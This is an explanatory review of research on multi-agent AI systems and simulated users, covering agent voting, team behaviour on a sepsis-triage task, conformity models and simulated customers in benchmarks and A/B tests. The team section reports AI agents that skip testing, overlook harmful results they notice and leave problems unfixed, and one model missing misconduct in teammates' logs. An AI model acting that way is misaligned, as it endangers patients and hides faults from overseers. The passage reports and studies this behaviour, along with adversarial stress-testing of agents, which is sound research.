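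All the models in the two studies are small by current standards. In the voting study, most also had to answer before explaining their reasoning. Two models that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 votes, so voting may help the strongest current models more than the averages suggest.

In the voting study, letting five agents see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 34% to 62%. But one teammate helped about as much as 29, and much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering again. On the Fermi problems, three rounds of discussion among five agents reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but hardly changed the error they shared. A software fault had shown some agents the wrong version of a teammate's answer, but Fortuna and Bertalanič got the same result after excluding the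 affected teams. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right.

### Agents that check less in a team

Voters do the same task and can be kept apart until their votes are counted, but when agents divide a job, being on a team can change how each one behaves. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent with teams of nine, in which a manager split a job into eight parts and gave each part to a programmer.

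In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but the data made it impossible to do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught among 100 test patients. A second task had a similar conflict between goals: to build a news recommender that attracted many views but showed little misinformation.

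Claude Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models, but the sepsis programs its teams built scored 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. But on the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer could not have predicted a team's score from a single agent's score, or the gap on one task from the gap on the other.

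With Mythos Preview, the finished program went untested more often when nine agents built it than when one did. If the agents had decided independently whether to test, the program would have gone untested less often. For example, if a lone agent tested in half of its runs, nine agents deciding independently at the same rate would all fail to test in only 1 run out of 512. The teams also noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix those they noticed. Agents tended to keep to their own part of the job, even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

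Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. In a regression, a statistical method that can hold other differences constant, the gap was only 4 points among runs with the same record of testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix. These behaviours therefore statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

That percentage is less certain than the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the behaviours from the agents' transcripts after seeing each run's final score. It had to support every label with a quotation, but knowing the score could still have influenced the labels. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The scores also reflect a choice of priorities, because a program that missed more sepsis cases cost less to run.

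The gap depended on how the researchers organised the team. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close it. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a shared safety document. A simulation with only an error rate and a number of agents cannot represent this difference, because teams with and without the remedy would have the same values.

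Current models also differ in how well they handle larger teams. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that when models had to check the logs of sixteen teammates for misconduct, Argon wrongly reported no misconduct in 6% of runs, while Astra and Sol checked all sixteen logs every time.

### Predicting a group from a response curve

If agents react to one another, a simulation of the group needs a rule for how they react. Researchers can measure this rule as a response curve, which gives, for each possible state of the group, the probability that an agent chooses a particular option.

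Testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a group. Every group settled on a single letter, and a theoretical model of the game closely matched the rise in agreement.

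The theoretical model treats all letters alike, but the groups settled on some letters more often than others. This happened even when agents showed no significant preference in their first choice, so an agent tested without a history would have seemed unbiased. In games with only two letters, the preference appeared by an agent's third interaction, because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent chose M 85% of the time after one history, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped.

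De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, fitted a response curve to agents that could see the opinions of everyone else in their group. Let m be the share of the group that supports the first of two opinions minus the share that supports the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

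Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference for the first opinion. The group is in balance when the agents' choices reproduce the existing split, so that

m = tanh(β(m + h))

If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. Fifty independent agents with this preference would usually split about 30 to 20. But a group whose agents follow the curve has two stable outcomes, with either about 99% supporting the first opinion or about 97% supporting the second. The outcome depends largely on where the group starts. If h is above about 0.27, the second outcome disappears and the group ends up with the opinion its members prefer.

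De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They then chose 20 pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents supporting the opinion the model did not favour. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups kept that opinion from those for which they abandoned it. The setting was simple, since the agents had no memory, chose between two opinions and had no task to complete. The curve also came from agents that could see a group's opinions, so the result shows that a group can be predicted from its members' reactions to those opinions, but does not show that it can be predicted from their answers in isolation.

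A curve for one group size may not hold for another. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that β falls for most models as groups grow, so agents in a group of 1,000 may follow the majority less than agents in a group of 50. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that simulated groups match the calculated outcome only above a critical size, so chance can decide the result in smaller groups.

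The form of the interaction also matters. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured how far an agent moves its opinion towards that of a single neighbour. Among five models, DeepSeek moved the most and Claude the least, but in written discussions among six agents, the Claude agents converged and the DeepSeek agents did not. Influence measured in written group discussions predicted convergence much better. Across 16 models, it had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread of opinions, so groups of more easily influenced agents tended to end up closer together.

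Yang also tested whether agreement comes from discussion, by starting the same group from different average opinions and checking whether the final average changed. When groups discussed how much of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen agents ended near the true figure of 71% whether they started low or high, so their consensus came from knowledge already in the model. DeepSeek and Gemini groups also reached agreement, but they did so by averaging their members' views and ended near their starting average.

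Magistrali and Shani (2026) likewise found in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* that tests of isolated agents did not reliably predict how a group would behave, but a curve fitted to the agents' ordinary interactions did.

Once researchers have a response curve, they can use it to simulate thousands of agents without calling a language model for each decision. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, worked out when this is accurate. If all agents react to the same public figure, such as the inflation rate, individual differences average out and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If each agent has its own inaccurate view of that figure and its response is strongly nonlinear, the error stops shrinking. In a simulated economy, the error for agents' decisions about whether to work levelled off at around 30 agents and was no smaller with 3,200.

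Itkin also recommends checking whether a group result depends on the agents' behaviour at all. The simulated economy, EconAgent, was known for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of unemployment to fall when output grows. Itkin found that the same relationship appeared even with a rule that contained no economic behaviour, because the way the simulation calculated output and employment produced it. Matching Okun's law was therefore no evidence that the language models behaved like real households.

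## Simulated customers compared with real people on τ-bench

One way to test a simulated customer is to give a person the same role and see whether the agent does equally well. Two research groups did this in 2026 with τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Their results came from real participants, unlike the generated "human" data in *Measuring the Validity Gap*.

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent has a company policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, using written instructions that the agent cannot see. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

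After the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the single correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain any facts the customer had to find out. The agent succeeds only if both checks pass. Some tasks are faulty, including the airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, but the faults are the same whether a person or a simulator plays the customer. They are more likely to hide a difference between people and simulators than to create one, because an agent that passes a task regardless of what the customer says will pass it with either.

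### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues first measured how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise the agent's score by almost nine points by switching the customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is better at playing a customer or had seen the tasks in its training data.

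They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Each participant attempted four tasks with the GPT-4o agent.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. Its average with simulated customers was 50%, because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. The averages differed by only about five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

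Seshadri and colleagues summarised these errors as a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with the simulator|

The sum runs over the six levels, and w is the share of human conversations at each level. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so overestimates cannot cancel underestimates. The calibration error for US participants was 15.1 percentage points.

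Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. Both comparisons used the same simulated results, so the difference in calibration error comes entirely from how well the agent served real people. Simulated results can match the real average and still be wrong in the details. The agent's average with speakers of Standard American English was almost exactly the simulated 50%, yet the calibration error was 11.7.

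The gap in success between the two dialect groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. A company that tested its agent only with the standard simulator would get one overall score, which would not show that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

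The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. For the conversations with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on misunderstandings. However, the human participants were paid to follow written instructions. Overlooking a line about gift cards counted as a customer error, whereas a real shopper knows how they want to pay.

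### Sorting tasks by the simulator's own results

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. The evidence about the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks, because the study ranked difficulty by the agent's success rate with simulated customers. Where that rate was 0%, the rate with real people could only match or exceed it, so any success with real people counted as an underestimate.

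Regression to the mean adds to the problem. Extreme results tend to be less extreme on a second measurement, because luck contributed to the first. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row 33% of the time, which puts the task in the 0% group.

The beta-binomial model roughly estimates the size of this effect. If a task had c successes in five runs, its expected success rate in new runs is (α + c)/(α + β + 5). GPT-4o's average success rate of 67.8% on all the shop tasks fixes the ratio of α to β, and the intraclass correlation ρ fixes their sum. Because ρ is unknown for these tasks, the table shows three values within the range found in other agent tests.

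| | First five runs | New runs, ρ = 0.7 | New runs, ρ = 0.5 | New runs, ρ = 0.3 | US participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the 0% level | 0% | 5% | 11% | 22% | 30.8% |
| Success at the 60% level | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 51% | 53% | 56% | 45.2% |
| Calibration error against the first runs | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15.1 |

With the same simulated customer, the agent would succeed in 5% to 22% of new runs on the "0%" tasks. Regression to the mean could therefore explain from a sixth to about 70% of the apparent underestimate. The rest may be real, but the group contains only three tasks, too few to support a claim about hard tasks in general. The simulator would also have a calibration error of 3 to 10 points when compared with itself, so some of the 15.1 points come from the method.

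The overestimate at the 60% level remains after this check because those tasks would score about the same in new runs. The published averages also imply that the agent did no better with people at the other four levels, and about 10 points worse on average, if each level had about the same number of conversations. Allowing for regression to the mean raises the overall overestimate from 5 points to roughly 6 to 10.

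Chance also complicates Seshadri and colleagues' evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. They asked the simulated customer to be less polite, reran the 18 tasks and found that 11 moved to a different difficulty level. But a task with a true success rate of 60% gets exactly three successes in five runs only 35% of the time. Even if every original success rate had been exactly right, seven or eight of the 18 tasks would have moved by chance. Repeating the runs with the original prompt would have shown how many moves to expect. Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by using one set of runs to group the tasks and another to measure success.

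### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a larger comparison. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer across all 165 shop and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate batches of participants each covered every task, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The researchers grouped the tasks by average success across all the simulators, so luck with one simulator had little effect on a task's group.

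The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The researchers describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent.

Their transcripts suggest why. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when asked again. GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, said without being asked that it did not remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The conversation took eight customer turns with the person and three with GPT-4o. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used polite phrases in 15.3%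 of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. People were also more likely to accuse the agent of a mistake, whereas simulators tended to suggest something else to try.

The researchers combined such measures into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each feature of behaviour, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its share of short messages scores about 7. Averaging the features within each of four areas gives D1 for communication style, D2 for how the customer shares information, D3 for clarification and D4 for reactions to errors. The index is then

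USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + Eval] / 6

Here the calibration error is a fraction between 0 and 1. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's ratings, on a 100-point scale.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one batch of participants with another. The table shows the index's components for some of the models, with calibration error in percentage points.

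| Customer | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | Calibration error | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

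The index is a poor guide for choosing a simulator to predict an agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the least human-like index scores, but its calibration error was the lowest of any simulator and equal to that of real people. GPT-5.1 had a much higher index and more than twice the calibration error. Calibration error has so little weight in the index that the nine-point difference in error between these two models changes the index by only 1.5 points.

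The calibration error of 8.1 for people is also partly noise. Each batch had one person per task, an average of about 33 conversations in each of the five difficulty groups, and chance alone would produce gaps of roughly that size. A simulator with the same error may therefore have a small bias that the study could not detect. But calibration error is never smaller than the difference in overall success, so a simulator with an error of 8.1 cannot have produced the 14-point overestimate.

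The participants also rated the agent after each conversation, and their ratings often contradicted τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what matters to customers. It does miss the quality of service, but customers cannot see the database, so they may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent ordered the wrong keyboard. Simulated customers' ratings could not replace people's either, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave it higher scores overall.

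### Whether simulators make agents look better

In both studies, the agent did worse on average with people than with the typical simulator. The exception is the group of three tasks on which the GPT-4o agent never succeeded with a simulated customer, and regression to the mean explains some of that result. The studies therefore mostly agree on the direction of bias, although *Lost in Simulation* reports both underestimates and overestimates, while the larger study reports that simulators generally inflate success.

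The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare. Seshadri and colleagues used an older agent, only shop tasks, and equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level, although the full set of shop tasks leans towards easier ones, with almost 70% of runs succeeding. The human baselines also differ, because the larger study kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that participants had played their parts properly and answered the survey responsibly. In a sample of 51 conversations, a researcher considered 40 acceptable, and GPT-5 rejected six of those. This filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the confusion that real customers cause. If so, the true gap between simulated and real customers is larger than the measured gap between 63.6% and 77.8%.

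Both studies found simulated customers too polite, but their findings on message length differ. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers averaged 13.4 words per message, close to the roughly 12.5 for Americans. The other study found that GPT-4o almost never sent the very short replies that made up 29% of people's messages. Both can be true, because people who mix one-word answers with long explanations can average the same length as a model that always writes one medium-length sentence.

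All participants in both studies acted out written scenarios with no money or flight at stake, and most of the US participants spoke English as their first language. The results show how the agent performs when a person, rather than a model, plays the customer. That is closer to deployment than a simulation, but these were not real customers.

### Whether simulators can still rank agents

Simulators are still useful when the success rates they produce are biased. A developer can run the same simulated customer against a new version of an agent every night, and repeated runs of all the shop tasks usually differ by only a few points. If the bias is about the same for every agent, the better agent will still score higher. Developers who use simulated shoppers to choose between product designs rely on the same reasoning.

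The comparisons with people on τ-bench cannot confirm this, because each had its human participants use only one agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also tested five simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they kept roughly the same order on the User-Sim Index. But this test only ranked simulators, and no human participants used the second agent.

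The best evidence on ranking agents comes from outside customer service. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started from 351 real sessions in which people used an agent to make things such as web apps, games and images. Six simulators played these users and repeated the work with nine agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each user reaction, for example as accepting, correcting or rejecting the work, and the researchers ranked the agents by how satisfied the users seemed. They compared each simulator's ranking with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

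The best simulator's ranking of nine agents had a Kendall's τ of 0.67 with the ranking from real users, meaning that it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs correctly. Guessing would get about 18. This simulator came from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compares simulated and real users in mathematics tutoring and document writing. The researchers' own simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, scored higher for realistic behaviour but had a τ of only 0.44, or 26 correct pairs. These figures may be too favourable, because the same judge labelled the real and simulated reactions, so any quirk in its labelling would affect both rankings. They also concern satisfaction with creative and technical work, so they do not show how well simulators would rank customer-service agents by completed tasks.

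One pair of conversations shows how a simulator can miss differences between agents. A user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both images, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into a separate image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". An overly agreeable customer rates every agent highly, which most benefits agents that do incomplete work.

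Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether existing measures of realism could detect a bad simulator. They planted ten faults, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work, abandon the original goal or favour a particular agent. The behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* detected none of them, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. None of the four detected the favouritism, which would directly distort a ranking. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also chosen the faults. A high realism score therefore does not establish that a simulator can compare agents fairly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends checking this more directly by using simulators to compare many agents, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether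 the ranking holds.

### Repairing the simulator with instructions and profiles

The simplest way to try to make a simulator more realistic is to tell the model to behave more like a person. The User-Sim Index study tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite phrases fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a typical name and city for each country, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 for Kenyans.

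In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on records of real people instead of general instructions. They took 7,275 users from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o turn each person's writing habits into a list of commands. One profile tells the simulator to repeat words for emphasis and includes examples from the person's own messages. They removed examples that came from the conversations used for testing.

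They then compared simulated conversations with 600 real ones. GPT-4o judged whether each pair matched in five respects, and the profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four (personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing) rose from 7% to 33%. This is a large improvement, but most simulated users were still unlike the person they represented. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles and played both the users and the agent, so its judgments may have favored habits it had itself picked out as important. Human judges would have made the test more independent.

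Zhu and colleagues next used the profiles on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and six models playing the customers. They first removed the emotional directions from the original tasks because models interpreted them differently. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Removing these directions raised average success on the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. Adding a real person's profile then lowered success to 64.9% on the shop tasks and from 48.3% to 45.1% on the airline tasks.

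The researchers present these drops of 3.5 and 3.2 points as evidence that real communication styles make the agent's job harder. The evidence is weak, because the effect varied between simulators from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5. Across the six models, the standard errors of the average changes are about 3.1 points for the shop and 2.5 for the airline, so neither change is clearly different from zero. Choosing different profiles at random also moved a model's score by an average of 5.9 points for the shop and 8.0 for the airline.

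A lower score also doesn't prove that the simulated customers had become more realistic. In one airline task, the customer had to cancel two reservations. With a terse profile, the simulator told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real customer who writes short messages still knows which flights they want to keep. Some of the failures may come from the prompt, which told the simulator to give the person's style the highest priority. No people attempted these tasks with the GPT-4.1 agent, so there is no human success rate to show whether the profiles made the simulation more realistic or only harder. The profiles also come from chats between a general assistant and mostly young people, who may write differently when an airline has lost their booking.

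### Simulators trained on user data

Another approach is to train a model on what users write, so that it no longer behaves like a helpful assistant. The results so far depend on what the trained model has to do. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators read 909 conversations between people and AI assistants and rated the assistant after every turn. At every model size, their average ratings correlated better with the people's own ratings than did those of models that had only received instructions. This is a direct check against people, but rating an existing conversation is easier than taking part in one.

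Trained simulators did poorly as customers on τ-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* includes four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people, so they did not share the usual bias towards easy customers. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. MIMESIS-9B, a newer trained simulator, came last of the six in the study of creative and technical work, both overall and in how well it reproduced the ranking of agents.

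All five models are small, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters where their names give a size, which may explain some of their problems. A larger model with the same training might write realistically and also keep track of a task. It could be tested with a method from Google Research's *ConvApparel*, which trains a simulator only on people's conversations with a good shopping agent and then pairs it with a deliberately bad agent. People became frustrated with the bad agent, so a realistic simulator should show frustration too. A simulator that stays cheerful has learned how customers sound but not how they respond to poor service, so it would be of little use for telling good agents from bad ones.

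### Customers made deliberately difficult

A developer can also search for simulated customers that make the agent fail, instead of simulating typical ones. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, which does this without changing what the customer wants. One model call tracks which parts of the customer's goal are complete, another plans the next move, and a third writes the message. StressSim tries different instructions for the planner, keeps those that cause the most failures, and asks a language model to vary them. It runs up to 20 trial conversations per task and repeats the search for each agent.

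The easiest way for the search to make an agent fail is to have the customer withhold information the agent needs. A language model therefore checks that the customer has supplied all the necessary information and behaves plausibly. Conversations that fail this check lower a candidate's score during the search, and the researchers excluded them from the final results.

The test covered 50 shop tasks, with five valid conversations for each. The table shows average success and pass^4, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of four conversations.

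| Agent | Success, standard customer | Success, StressSim | pass^4, standard customer | pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0% |

Simulated customers whose bad habits were written by hand had less consistent effects. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, customers who sent their requests in fragments reduced pass^4 on the shop tasks to 14.4%, but emotional customers raised it to 39.2%. Instructions that worked against one agent also did not always work against others. Those that StressSim developed against the small model GPT-5.4 nano cut Gemini's pass^4 to 18.4% but had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed set of awkward customers could therefore miss an agent's particular weaknesses.

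The most common tactic on the shop tasks was to withhold a condition, an order number or a further request until later in the conversation. People do something similar when they answer only what the agent has asked. Other instructions had the customer change their mind just before confirming a purchase or combine changes to several items. A real customer might do any of these things, and a developer can read the failed conversations and fix the agent.

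Two people read 100 of the conversations and judged whether each was valid, including whether the customer seemed natural. One agreed with the automatic judge on overall validity with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and the other with 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But Sharma and colleagues did not compare the simulated customers with real ones, and nobody knows how many customers behave like those the search found. A pass^4 of 10% therefore means that the agent has weaknesses a plausible customer could expose, but a developer can't use it to forecast how the agent would perform in a shop without records of real conversations that show how common such customers are.

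## Simulated shoppers in place of live product tests

Companies also simulate customers to predict the effect of a change, such as a new banner or page layout. The target is then a difference, not a success rate:

effect = average response to the new version − average response to the old version

The difference between two versions should be easier to simulate than the result for either one, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. If simulated click rates are 5 percentage points too high for every banner, the difference between two banners is still correct. But most changes have very small effects, so a slight error that differs between the versions can be larger than the effect.

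### A live test and its simulated version

In a live A/B test, a company picks at random which version each customer sees. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in habits the company has never recorded. Any difference between the groups' results beyond chance must then come from the version they saw.

A live test can require a large number of customers. Suppose a new banner raises the share of customers who click from 5.0% to 5.1%. By the standard formula, the company needs about 750,000 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

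In the simulated version, a language model receives a customer's profile, one of the two designs and a decision to make. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics. The model receives either the old banner, which offers free shipping on orders over $25, or the new one, which offers members 20% off, and answers whether this shopper would click.

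*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) builds profiles of simulated users from records of user behaviour. It contrasts these with the profiles in an earlier system, SimAB, which generated them from screenshots of the designs under test.

### Amazon's past experiments

Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, compared simulations with 67 past live tests of marketing banners on a large shopping site. For each test, they randomly picked 1,000 of the customers who had taken part and gave each customer's behavioural profile to a general-purpose model. Showing every simulated customer both versions, in random order, cut the standard error by a factor of 2.4 compared with splitting the customers into two groups.

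The simulated effects were much too large, with an average error several times the median real effect. Hut and Masoero also classified each test as launch, harmful or inconclusive. The simulation gave the same verdict as the live test 41% of the time (standard error 6 points), compared with 33% expected from guessing.

The simulation matched the direction of the live result in 70% of tests, but two versions of the paper interpret this differently. In the version published at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, Hut and Masoero conclude that the simulator "captures directional signal". A second version reports the same scores but compares them with simple forecasts that use no information about the banners, and also gives the score that a repeat of the live test would get.

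| Forecast | Same direction as the live test | Sign overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 50% | 0.66 |
| Always predict an improvement | 57% | not given |
| Always give a 50% chance of improvement | not applicable | 0.75 |
| The simulation | 70% | 0.70 |
| A repeat of the live test | 69% | not given |

Sign overlap is 1 minus the average gap between the live test's and the simulation's probabilities that a change helped. The conference version treated 0.50 as the score for guessing, which made 0.70 look good. But many of the live probabilities were close to 50%, so a forecaster who always answers "50%" scores 0.75.

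Agreement on direction is harder to interpret. The live results are so noisy that two runs of the same test would agree only 69% of the time, so even a forecaster who always knew the true direction would match at most about 81% of the recorded results. The simulation appeared to do as well as a second live test, but it also leaned towards predicting improvements, which could have raised its agreement because most of the live results were positive.

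The simulation matched about 47 of the 67 tests, compared with 38 for always predicting an improvement. The nine extra matches must come from tests where the simulation predicted a decline. They would be impressive if it predicted 15 declines and got 12 right, but it would gain the same nine matches by getting 27 of 45 right, which is not much better than chance. The paper doesn't report how many declines the simulation predicted, and its second version concludes that the agreement is not clear evidence of a signal.

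Hut and Masoero then tried to correct the size of the effects. They had the model predict how often customers had clicked before each experiment, compared the predictions with the records, and fitted a correction curve. On 16 of the experiments, this curve reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77.

Much of that gain could come from making every forecast smaller. If the real effect is 1% and the simulation predicts 10%, replacing the prediction with zero cuts the squared error from 81 to 1 without using any information about the banner. Hut and Masoero don't report how well a forecast of no effect would have done. If the simulated customers answer only yes or no, the correction multiplies the predicted effect by a single positive number, so it cannot fix a prediction in the wrong direction.

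Hut and Masoero knew which customers had taken part in each experiment, which also made the comparison easier than a real forecast. A company planning a new test would have to predict who will see the change.

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, had better results with larger changes. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sent 600 agents to each of 50 shops to browse the old and new designs in a real web browser. It based the agents' profiles on each shop's past traffic, including how sensitive buyers were to price and how widely they browsed. In 77% of shops (95% interval: 66% to 87%), the simulation correctly predicted whether real shoppers added products to their carts more or less often with the new design. The predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.55.

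Agreement fell to 44% when Li and colleagues gave the agents a product to look for and instructions on deciding whether to buy, but no buyer profile. However, they had selected shops with plenty of traffic and substantial design changes, so the live results were probably less noisy than Amazon's. They also don't report how often they would have been right by predicting the same direction every time.

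### Copies of 40 shoppers

Simulated customers can match real ones on average even if none of them resembles the person it represents. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their simulated copies one by one. Forty people each completed two shopping tasks, such as finding a jacket under $200 for a hike, with Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. They also answered a long survey about their background, shopping habits, personality and daily routine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then played each person and repeated the tasks.

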